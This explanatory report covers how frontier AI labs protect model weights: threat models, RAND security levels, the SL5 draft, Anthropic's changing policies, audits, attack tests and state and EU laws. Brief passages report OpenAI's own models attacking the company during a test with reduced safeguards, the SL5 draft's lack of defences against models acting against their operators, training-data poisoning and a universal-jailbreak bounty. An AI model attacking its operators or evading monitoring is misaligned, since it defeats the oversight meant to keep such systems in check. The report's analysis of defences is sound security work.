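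All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. The post supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least until then, but it also means the company knew who its critics were. OpenAI hasn't specified what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have dismissed an uncritical employee for the same thing.

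Several laws protect some disclosures. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, people can't be held liable under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California bars employers from retaliating against staff who report suspected violations to the authorities or to a superior. Since January 2026, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has also protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

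These laws mainly cover reports to authorities, lawyers and people inside the company. They don't clearly cover an employee who sends material to an outside evaluator such as METR, so a lab that works with evaluators needs its own written rules. Those rules should specify who may share material, what they may share without asking, and who will answer questions within a day. A researcher can then cooperate with an evaluator without guessing what is allowed, and the lab can punish a real leak without appearing to punish criticism. The insider-risk team should also have no authority to search for the source of a report to a regulator. If the team suspects that the person who made the report also took trade secrets, an outside lawyer can decide which records the team may open.

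## Matching controls to attackers: security levels and company policies

A lab that applied every control described so far at full strength would have little time for other work, so it has to choose which controls to apply, and how strictly, based on the attackers it wants to stop.

### From a threat model to a list of controls

A threat model sets out what a lab is protecting, who might want it and how they could get it. Tallow, the invented lab, turns one into a list of controls as follows:

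1. It picks an asset and an attacker, here the weights of its best model and a criminal group of RAND's third class.
2. It lists the group's possible routes to the weights. RAND's 38 attack vectors are a good start, and Anthropic also suggests MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use.
3. It estimates the group's chance of success by each route.
4. Next to each route, it writes the controls that would block, reveal or slow the group. The checklist from RAND helps because it pairs each control with the threats it reduces. Encrypting the weights and restricting access to them, for example, counts against both theft and attacks through suppliers.
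5. It looks for routes without controls, and for controls that don't affect any route.
6. It gives every control an owner, a deadline and a test.

The lab makes the choice in step 1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, describe what is probably needed to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but leave companies to decide which insights deserve that protection.

The estimates in step 3 decide where the money goes. Suppose Tallow considers four routes and compares two ways of spending the same budget.

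| Route to the weights | Chance of success now | All spent on logins | Spread over three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| Forgotten copy of the weights | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Supplier's software | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Intruder in the building | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| At least one route works | 68% | 48% | 31% |

Even with excellent login security, the group still has an almost even chance of succeeding, because it can use the forgotten copy. The percentages are guesses, and the routes may not be independent, but the comparison would hold even if each guess were somewhat wrong.

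Step 5 can also save work. If all of Tallow's staff log in with security keys and the lab has switched off passwords, Tallow can drop a rule that requires monthly password changes, because the rule no longer protects anything.

### Everyday controls at SL1, SL3 and SL5

The SL5 column in the table below follows the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The other columns show what Tallow would choose against amateurs (SL1) and against criminal groups and insiders (SL3). Each level keeps the useful controls of the levels below it.

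| | SL1 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Locked doors and a staffed reception | Logged and escorted visitors; badge and PIN for server rooms | Vestibules at every entrance; two authorised people always present |
| Login | Any second factor | Security keys for everyone; a colleague approves access to weights | Two people approve work on weights, one of them from the top vetting tier |
| Network | Firewall and prompt updates | Outbound traffic denied by default and capped; alerts watched day and night | No outside connection; a physical cap around the weights |
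| Engineering | No passwords in code | Reviewed and signed code in production; pinned packages | Only tested and signed code near the weights |
| Staff | Basic training; accounts closed when people leave | Access tied to roles; joined badge, login and network records | Five vetting tiers; interviews with references; close monitoring |

Moving from SL1 to SL3 mostly means applying familiar controls everywhere and involving a second person in the riskiest actions. A researcher would notice the difference a few times a week. At SL5, researchers who work with the weights would notice the controls all day, because they couldn't open a website or try out new code in the same environment as the model.

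### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

In 2024, RAND offered its security levels as rough benchmarks. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned one of them into a framework of 262 controls, adapted from the NIST catalogue that also contains the rules for visitor records. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible and are meant to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them so that a lab can introduce them gradually within six to twelve months.

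A lab starting from nothing would have to introduce about ten controls a week to finish in six months, or five a week to finish in a year. Few labs start from nothing, because a company with ordinary security already keeps visitor records and manages accounts. But the schedule is RAND's design goal and isn't based on a lab that has met it. Some controls will take longest at the labs that need them most. For example, a company whose engineers have kept nearly all their code in one repository for years can't divide it up in a week.

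The NIST catalogue is practical to build on because auditors, cloud providers and many security staff already know its codes. Its main weakness is that it leaves details open, so a lab that fills them in leniently could meet a long list of controls and still be poorly protected.

The framework makes it harder for a company to argue that protection against criminals is too far off to plan for. If RAND's time estimate is roughly right, a lab that decided today to pursue SL3 protection could have it within a year, about as long as some labs take to develop a new generation of models.

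### The SL5 draft and its long lead times

The draft SL5 standard contains 43 controls in ten families, according to a June 2026 update by Thiergart and colleagues. It reprints controls from the NIST catalogue and adds what is different for SL5. The draft is shorter than the SL3 framework only because it is incomplete. So far it covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. Most of the other controls in existing high-security standards are also necessary, and later versions will add them.

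The goal is to let a lab switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a lab would earn more from its models' internal research than from selling access to them, so unlike a lab that depends on revenue from customers, it could afford to cut its best models off from the internet.

Inside the isolated network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which contain as little software as possible. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there, and every program has to pass tests and be signed before it runs. When AI models design and run their own experiments, they do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

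Each enclave has to fit in one building, and a physical limit caps how fast data can leave it. Data too large for the link travels on encrypted disks. These limits could rule out training one model across several sites, because sites normally have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day.

The chips that train and run models also need to change. Under the draft, a chip must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer it is plugged into. The chip has to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software before anyone sends it data. The data arrives encrypted, and only the chip can decrypt it. Current chips don't meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and the manufacturers' threat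 models exclude physical attacks. Labs can't fix this themselves, and designing a chip takes years, so labs have to start asking manufacturers for these changes now.

Thiergart and colleagues are candid about what they don't know how to do:

- **Vetting.** A private company may be unable to screen staff well enough to stop the best intelligence services, so governments may have to help.
- **Incoming data.** Text or images from outside could contain material that corrupts a model during training. The draft holds all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but no screening method works reliably against a skilled attacker.
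- **Links between sites.** Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Even that may not be enough against a state.

The draft also has no measures specific to AI models that act against their operators, although many of its defences against spies would hinder such models too. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to building anything.

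The models that need SL5 could arrive before the protection designed for them. The group behind the draft wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and its example of why labs need SL5 is OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's ASL-2 standard lists measures, while its ASL-3 standard, for more dangerous models, describes a result. Since October 2024, ASL-3 has required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic has to write a report arguing that its controls achieve this. The company can't satisfy this standard by completing a checklist, and it can replace a control as soon as attackers find a way around it. But outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument.

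Anthropic specifies attackers in more detail than most companies do. ASL-3 covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

The company expected this to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 150 to 300 people at a lab of 3,000. The share is a rough test for other labs, since hiring is harder to fake than a policy. A company that claims similar protection with 1 percent of its staff should be able to explain how.

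The 2025 version also said what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 before the controls were ready. The company could use a temporary substitute with the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If that was impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

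### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The term is misleading because it depends on access rather than skill. It includes anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A junior engineer who meets either condition is therefore a sophisticated insider, while a salesperson with expert hacking skills who meets neither is a basic one, unless a state controls them.

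Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 addresses the danger of many people getting a model without its safeguards and using it to make weapons. An insider who takes a copy for one rival company doesn't create that danger unless the copy spreads. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it doesn't address whether the weights are safe from theft. The timing also suggests the company may have adjusted the standard to fit the controls it had. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, so a lab can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

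Critics have argued that Anthropic may not meet even the narrower standard. Its weights run on machines owned by cloud companies, whose executives and technicians can access the hardware. If these people don't count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them, and one critic doubted that it was. If they do count, the critic estimated that the exclusion covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that other readers had expected.

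An Anthropic employee replied that he took the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, which would put data-centre staff without that access in scope. His impression was that the company was well protected against them, though he said the judgement wasn't his to make. Another defender pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no operator can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited time alone with a machine have a long record of defeating such designs.

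The policy's wording doesn't settle who is right. Thiergart and colleagues found that the makers of AI chips don't claim their chips resist physical attacks, which gives the critic some support. But a technician would also need time, equipment and a way past the guards and cameras, and the critic assumed help from senior managers. Outsiders would learn more from a public count of the people with physical access, and a test in which experts attack a real server, than from further argument over the definition.

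### What Anthropic's 2026 versions kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The company cited a collective-action problem, arguing that if one careful lab stops to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace and the world may be no safer. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone.

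| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 security required | Anthropic keeps or improves its ASL-3 protections |
| A model greatly speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Anthropic pursues research on stronger security and logs all critical development work; it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry |
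| Safeguards aren't ready | Temporary substitutes, or else deletion of the weights; a pause in training comparable models | A published report on whether the benefits justify the risks; a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead |

The new policy keeps the controls that already existed in 2025. The main loss is a nearly unconditional promise to protect the most capable models against states. A footnote in the 2025 version made an exception, letting Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without similar safeguards. The new policy makes that exception the starting point.

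The policy is also less clear about which attackers it aims to stop. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the security part of its ASL-3 protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". For the same models, it recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. This is a lower bar than ASL-3, which was written to stop criminals and corporate spies.

The new version is more ambitious about insiders. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". For models that could automate research, it recommends controls strong enough that even a company's chief executive couldn't misuse them to cause a catastrophe. These plans address the people ASL-3 leaves out, but only for more capable models.

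Between February and July, the policy's thresholds changed, while the security measures in its main table hardly did. In version 3.0, the research threshold was met if a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In version 3.4, it is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubles and automation is the probable cause. A threshold can affect security as much as the controls it triggers, because it determines when they become necessary.

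Anthropic now publishes details of its planned controls in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it updates and reports on. These goals "are not hard commitments", though the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. Readers now get more information about actual work, such as the prototypes of isolated networks, than they did under the old policy, but less assurance that Anthropic will finish the work before it finishes a dangerous model.

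### What other companies commit to

The best-known criticism of the other labs comes from people behind RAND's levels, in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. They wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI didn't commit to any concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. The proposal is undated and both companies have revised their policies over time, so these statements may no longer be true. DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended levels up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

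Meta and xAI were less specific in 2025. Meta promised to protect models above its risk thresholds against hacking and theft, but didn't link that protection to a RAND level. xAI aimed to stop a motivated attacker who isn't working for a state. That goal is close to ASL-3's, but xAI gave much less detail about how it would meet it.

These differences matter to the public because a thief needs to steal from only one lab. Suppose three labs hold equally dangerous models and have a 2, 5 and 20 percent chance of losing the weights each year. The chance that at least one model leaks is about 25 percent. Making theft impossible at the safest lab would lower that only to 24 percent, while cutting the weakest lab's risk to 5 percent would lower it to 12 percent. This supports Anthropic's claim that one company can't solve the problem alone. It also suggests that a common minimum of SL3 would reduce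 the risk more than raising one lab to SL5, at least against criminals.

OpenAI's practice has changed faster than these comparisons show. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives two reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach "Critical", the level for the most dangerous hacking skills in the company's risk framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also reports continuous monitoring and a system that inspects the tokens OpenAI's models produce or read.

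These measures respond to a different threat model from RAND's. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attackers are the company's own models, which were running with reduced safeguards during a test. Network isolation and narrow permissions protect against both thieves and models, so they suit a lab that can't yet tell which threat will come first.

### The argument over speed

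Former OpenAI employees say the company's security suffered because it wanted to stay ahead. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China’s leading AI lab", according to the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. He meant that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into OpenAI's internal messages. Will DePue complained that AI leaders put speed ahead of other concerns, including protection from "our greatest national adversaries".

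OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The arrest over the hidden recorder supports her claim to some extent, since staff found the device and helped identify a suspect. But neither the investment nor the arrest is evidence against the complaint that managers heard warnings for years and put them aside. Neither side has published figures that would settle the dispute, such as how many security projects the company postponed to meet a release date.

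The incentives make the complaint plausible. IFP argues that a lab bears only part of the harm from a theft but all of the harm from a delay. Suppose new controls would set a lab back by one month, and a theft would give a foreign rival a nine-month gain. If the lab gave equal weight to each month it lost and each month the rival gained, the controls would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of theft by more than 11 percentage points (1 ÷ 9). In practice, a month's delay sends customers to a domestic competitor, while much of the harm from a theft falls on the country. The lab will therefore demand a larger reduction than the public would.

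Many everyday controls don't involve this trade-off. Security keys and memory-safe languages even saved Google's staff time. The trade-off does apply to project compartments, isolated networks and approvals that keep people waiting. Competition may be a valid reason for a lab not to have SL5, but it is a much weaker reason not to use security keys or read visitor logs.

IFP and the SL5 draft both propose reducing the cost by having labs and governments develop the chips, buildings and vetting procedures now, but put them into use only when a model needs them. This takes money but little research time. However, it relies on someone recognising early enough that a model needs this protection. If putting the controls into use takes six months and a thief needs three, a lab that waits for clear evidence of danger will be too late.

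Brockman argues in *The Defender's Window* that AI will make security cheaper. At OpenAI, models check code changes, search for weak points that an attacker could combine, and sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. As an example, he had a public model examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. A personal website is far simpler than a lab's network, and attackers can use similar models, as Brockman says. His example is more convincing for small, tedious faults, which people rarely have time to fix and agents can now find in large numbers.

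OpenAI gave up some speed in 2026 when it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. It restarted the run on 28 August. According to Reuters, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security that month. A product executive may get engineers to cooperate more readily than a security department could, though he also has products to deliver.

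OpenAI's quarter of production engineers can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 5 to 10 percent of all staff. If production engineers made up a fifth of OpenAI's workforce, the move would involve 5 percent of its staff. How long they stay matters more. In early November, after Reuters had asked about the employees' concerns, OpenAI announced plans for its "next internal security sprint". A sprint is a good way to clear a backlog of old faults, but reviewing exceptions, reading alerts and removing unused permissions are continuous tasks. A lab needs people who will keep doing them after the engineers have returned to their products.

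## Audits, attack tests and legal duties

Once a lab has chosen its controls, someone has to check whether they work. A control can be documented and used every day and still fail to stop an attacker, so documentation, daily use and effectiveness each require different evidence.

### Checking a visitor log

Suppose an outside auditor examines the visitor log at Tallow, the invented lab. The auditor first reads the policy requiring reception to log every visitor, but this shows only that the control exists.

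To learn whether reception follows the policy, the auditor picks entries at random from the year's 15,000 and checks that each is complete. If 2 percent of entries lack an exit time, a sample of 25 has a 60 percent chance of including none of them (0.98²⁵), while a sample of 150 has a 5 percent chance.

To find visitors who were never logged, an auditor has to start from a record other than the visitor log, for example by picking 50 visitors from the lobby camera footage and looking for each of them in the log. The auditor can't find unlogged visitors by sampling log entries, however large the sample.

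Finally, a tester tries to get into the building without appearing in the visitor log. The tester may be able to walk in through the loading bay with the caterers even if the receptionists fill in the log perfectly.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tallow has a visitor log | A written policy and a form at reception | Nobody fills in the form |
| Reception uses the log | Complete entries in the sample, and an entry for every visitor on the footage | An intruder avoids reception |
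| The log works against an attacker | A tester tries several times to enter unrecorded and fails | A more patient intruder succeeds |

For security keys, the matching evidence would be a rule requiring them, a month's login counts broken down by login method, and the results of a test using a fake login page.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Labs mostly publish evidence that they have controls and operate them, and it usually takes one of two forms.

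SOC 2 is a kind of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against the institute's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor tests this largely by sampling records. The company decides which system the report covers and writes the list of controls. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

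ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, reviews the results and corrects faults. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including physical entry, secure authentication, monitoring and secure coding, and a company can leave one out if it justifies the omission. The company also chooses what the certificate covers, which may be the whole firm or one product. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

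By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate on their public trust pages. Google has both for its cloud services, through which it sells access to its models. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, the products whose customers ask for such reports.

These documents give customers some evidence of whether a supplier handles data carefully, but much less about whether it protects model weights. Tallow could get a clean Type II report on its customer service even if the audit excluded the research cluster that holds its next model. Neither standard specifies an attacker to defend against. The auditor may confirm that managers reviewed the access lists every quarter, but won't try to use a stolen session token.

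Companies can also receive security certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how US industries enforce security standards, reports that this sometimes happened with firms that handle payment cards, because some of the scanning tools used to check them missed known flaws.

Comparing labs by their paperwork is also difficult. Mitch and colleagues note that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of sources, including SOC 2, the NIST catalogue and RAND's report on model weights.

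### Attacking the lab with permission

A red team attacks a company with its permission to find out what a real attacker could do. Tallow tests the protection of its weights like this:

1. Tallow sets a goal. The testers have to copy a dummy file, which is as large as the real weights and stored beside them, to a server outside the lab.
2. It sets limits. The testers may deceive staff but not threaten them, and may not open customer data.
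3. Only four people at Tallow know the dates, so the security team reacts as it would to a real intruder. Any of the four can stop the test by phone.
4. The testers start with an ordinary engineer's laptop and login. A real attacker will probably get these sooner or later, and weeks of phishing would use up the budget.
5. The testers write down the time of every step.
6. Afterwards, testers and defenders compare their timelines, Tallow fixes what they found, and the testers try again.

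An attack test shows more than whether the testers got the file. Suppose they copied it on the ninth day, but an analyst had dismissed an alert about them as harmless on the second. Tallow then has a triage problem, which more sensors won't fix. It is also useful to measure how long containment took and how many of the testers' steps left no record.

In a physical entry test, testers try to get into the building, for example by following an employee in, posing as a technician or arriving with a plausible work order. Tallow records how many attempts ended without a log entry, how far each tester got, and how long it took before anyone asked who they were. Managers shouldn't punish a receptionist who let a tester in, because the next receptionist would hide a mistake.

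Testers carry a letter of authorisation, which must come from someone with the right to give it. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to break in, but the county said the state had no authority to permit that. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A lab that rents its offices or data-centre space needs the owner's agreement before testers try to break in.

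A successful attack test shows that a route existed that day for people with the testers' skills, but a failed test shows much less. An attack that works half the time is as likely as not to fail in a single test, and even ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The testers also have less time than the attackers they imitate. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, while a criminal group of ten, RAND's third class, puts in about 170 over four months. Starting with a laptop and login partly makes up for this. A failed attack is still good news, especially if the defenders noticed it early, but Tallow should report it as "three people failed in two weeks" rather than "the weights are secure".

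### Bug bounties and incident drills

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws. The company publishes which systems people may test and what they must not do, and promises not to sue anyone who keeps to the rules. Researchers look where the rewards are, so a month with few reports may mean that the lab has few flaws or that few people were looking. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000, a sensible way to attract more skilled people.

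Bounties cover only some routes of attack, and almost none invites strangers to enter a building or bribe an employee. Some bounties also address risks other than theft. Anthropic's 2025 policy includes one for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. This bounty tests whether customers can misuse the model, so a lab could get good results even if a copy of the weights were on an open server.

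The large AI labs publish little about their own attack tests, and none appears to publish results of physical entry tests. In its policy, Anthropic expected the audit programme for its ASL-3 standard to include sample-based checks of how controls operated and broad tests by independent red-teamers, but it hasn't released detailed results.

The most informative public results have come from two break-ins by outsiders, Hacktron's at OpenAI and Cathedral's at Anthropic. The Hacktron team stopped voluntarily, so its attack doesn't show how much further an intruder could have gone.

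Staff practise responding to incidents in tabletop and live drills. A tabletop drill takes an afternoon and needs only a meeting room. Someone reads out a scenario in stages, such as a large transfer from the weights servers on a Sunday, and the participants say what they would do. In a live drill, they carry out the response, and Tallow measures how many minutes it takes someone to answer the alert, end the sessions and cut the connection.

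Drills are particularly good at exposing unclear authority. If an analyst has to spend three hours finding someone authorized to take the model offline for customers, a thief with an uncapped one-gigabit link can copy a terabyte in that time. A drill can also include an awkward decision, such as whether to halt an expensive evaluation because of one odd alert. OpenAI's responders faced that decision in June 2026 and let the run continue.

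### What the laws require

Four laws touch these controls directly.

| Law | Who it covers | Main security duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | January 2026 |
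| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Publish and follow such a framework "in detail"; file a disclosure statement | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds | File a disclosure statement; publish and follow such a framework; pay for a yearly independent audit | January 2027 for the statement, January 2028 for the rest |

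Of the four laws, only the EU's requires a level of protection, which it calls "adequate" without defining the term, and only the EU's mentions physical infrastructure in its security duty. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. They commit to naming the attackers their security is meant to stop, who must include insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. The code also recommends measures such as encrypting weights, restricting physical access and running red-team tests, and it lets a company substitute others that achieve the same objectives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

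The California law requires large developers to disclose how they protect their models but sets no minimum standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must describe how they protect unreleased weights against tampering and transfer by insiders or outsiders. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires each developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially false statements about doing so. Publishing a vague promise is therefore less legally risky for a company than publishing a precise one.

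New York's legislators tried to limit this in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires the framework to describe the company's practices in detail. The disclosure statement, which goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, is mostly administrative and lists owners, addresses and contacts rather than security controls. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

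All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Espionage that hurts nobody would therefore not trigger a report under that heading. The EU code is stricter, since its signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

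### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of the California bill would have required them from 2030, two years later than Illinois does, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow.

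The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the rules for the audit:

- The auditor needs proven competence, including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor reads them on site and takes no copies.
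- The report covers whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor must check whether the company follows its own framework. If the company promised access logs and security keys in that framework, the auditor can look for both, which is more than California's law achieves. But the act doesn't require anyone to run attack tests on the company, and the auditor can't fail a company for planning too little. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

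Fines in New York and Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company these laws cover. The EU can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader move from disclosure to independent verification. Congress may build on the Illinois law or replace it. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would combine independent audits with a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

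### Whether mandated standards improve security

Other industries have had compulsory security standards for decades. Mitch and colleagues compared the US rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health care, the electric grid, payment cards and government contractors. They couldn't determine which approach produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. But they did find evidence that companies often don't follow security rules when nobody independent checks.

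In health care, the government at first relied mainly on companies' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors declare their own compliance until a 2019 audit found that some lacked multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

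Effective checks require enough people to carry them out. At one point, the health regulator had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. A regulator of frontier AI would have a far easier job, since with 60 investigators and ten companies to cover, it could assign six to each.

Rules also go out of date. A review of the chemical programme found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

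Security rules can list measures, as Anthropic's ASL-2 standard does, or require a result, as ASL-3 does. Experts told Mitch and colleagues that companies given a list may check off each item and assume they are secure. If the rule requires a result, such as "deter theft", an inspector has to judge whether each site's measures are good enough. AI labs could reasonably have fixed rules for login methods and log retention, and required results for protecting weights.

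Nuclear regulation comes closest to testing outcomes. The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence a plant needs to operate. It also stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years, and the guards have to show that they can stop it. A similar test for an AI lab would need government red teams, which Mitch and colleagues include in the strictest of their four proposals. They rate that proposal as the most secure and the most costly for companies. These ratings are their judgement, since nobody has tried the proposal.

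Mandated standards probably improve basic security at careless companies, provided someone independent checks compliance. There is much less reason to expect an audit alone to protect a lab from a foreign intelligence service.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Labs have good reasons to keep some details secret. Alert thresholds and the locations of decoys, for example, are useful only while attackers don't know them. An audit report that lists every weakness is worth stealing, and each auditor with a copy gives attackers another target. Publishing the results of a failed test before the lab has fixed the fault would be reckless.

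Secrecy also protects careless labs. The companies that wrongly declared themselves compliant in health care and defence looked the same from outside as those that told the truth. Customers and the public can't judge a claim of strong security if only the company has checked it. A good control should also still work when some details about it are public. For example, a fake login page can't use a security key, even though anyone can read how the keys work.

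The state laws largely let the developer decide which details to remove from its documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for at least five years. In Illinois the auditor can read the full documents, but the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. Officials may therefore have to trust the developer's judgement about what to withhold from them.

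A better division is to publish results and withhold settings. The nuclear regulator similarly reports the overall results of its mock attacks to Congress but keeps each plant's weaknesses secret. Without showing a thief where to break in, Tallow could publish how many attack tests it ran, how long each lasted, how many testers reached the dummy file, the median time until somebody noticed a tester, and how many faults remained unfixed after 90 days.
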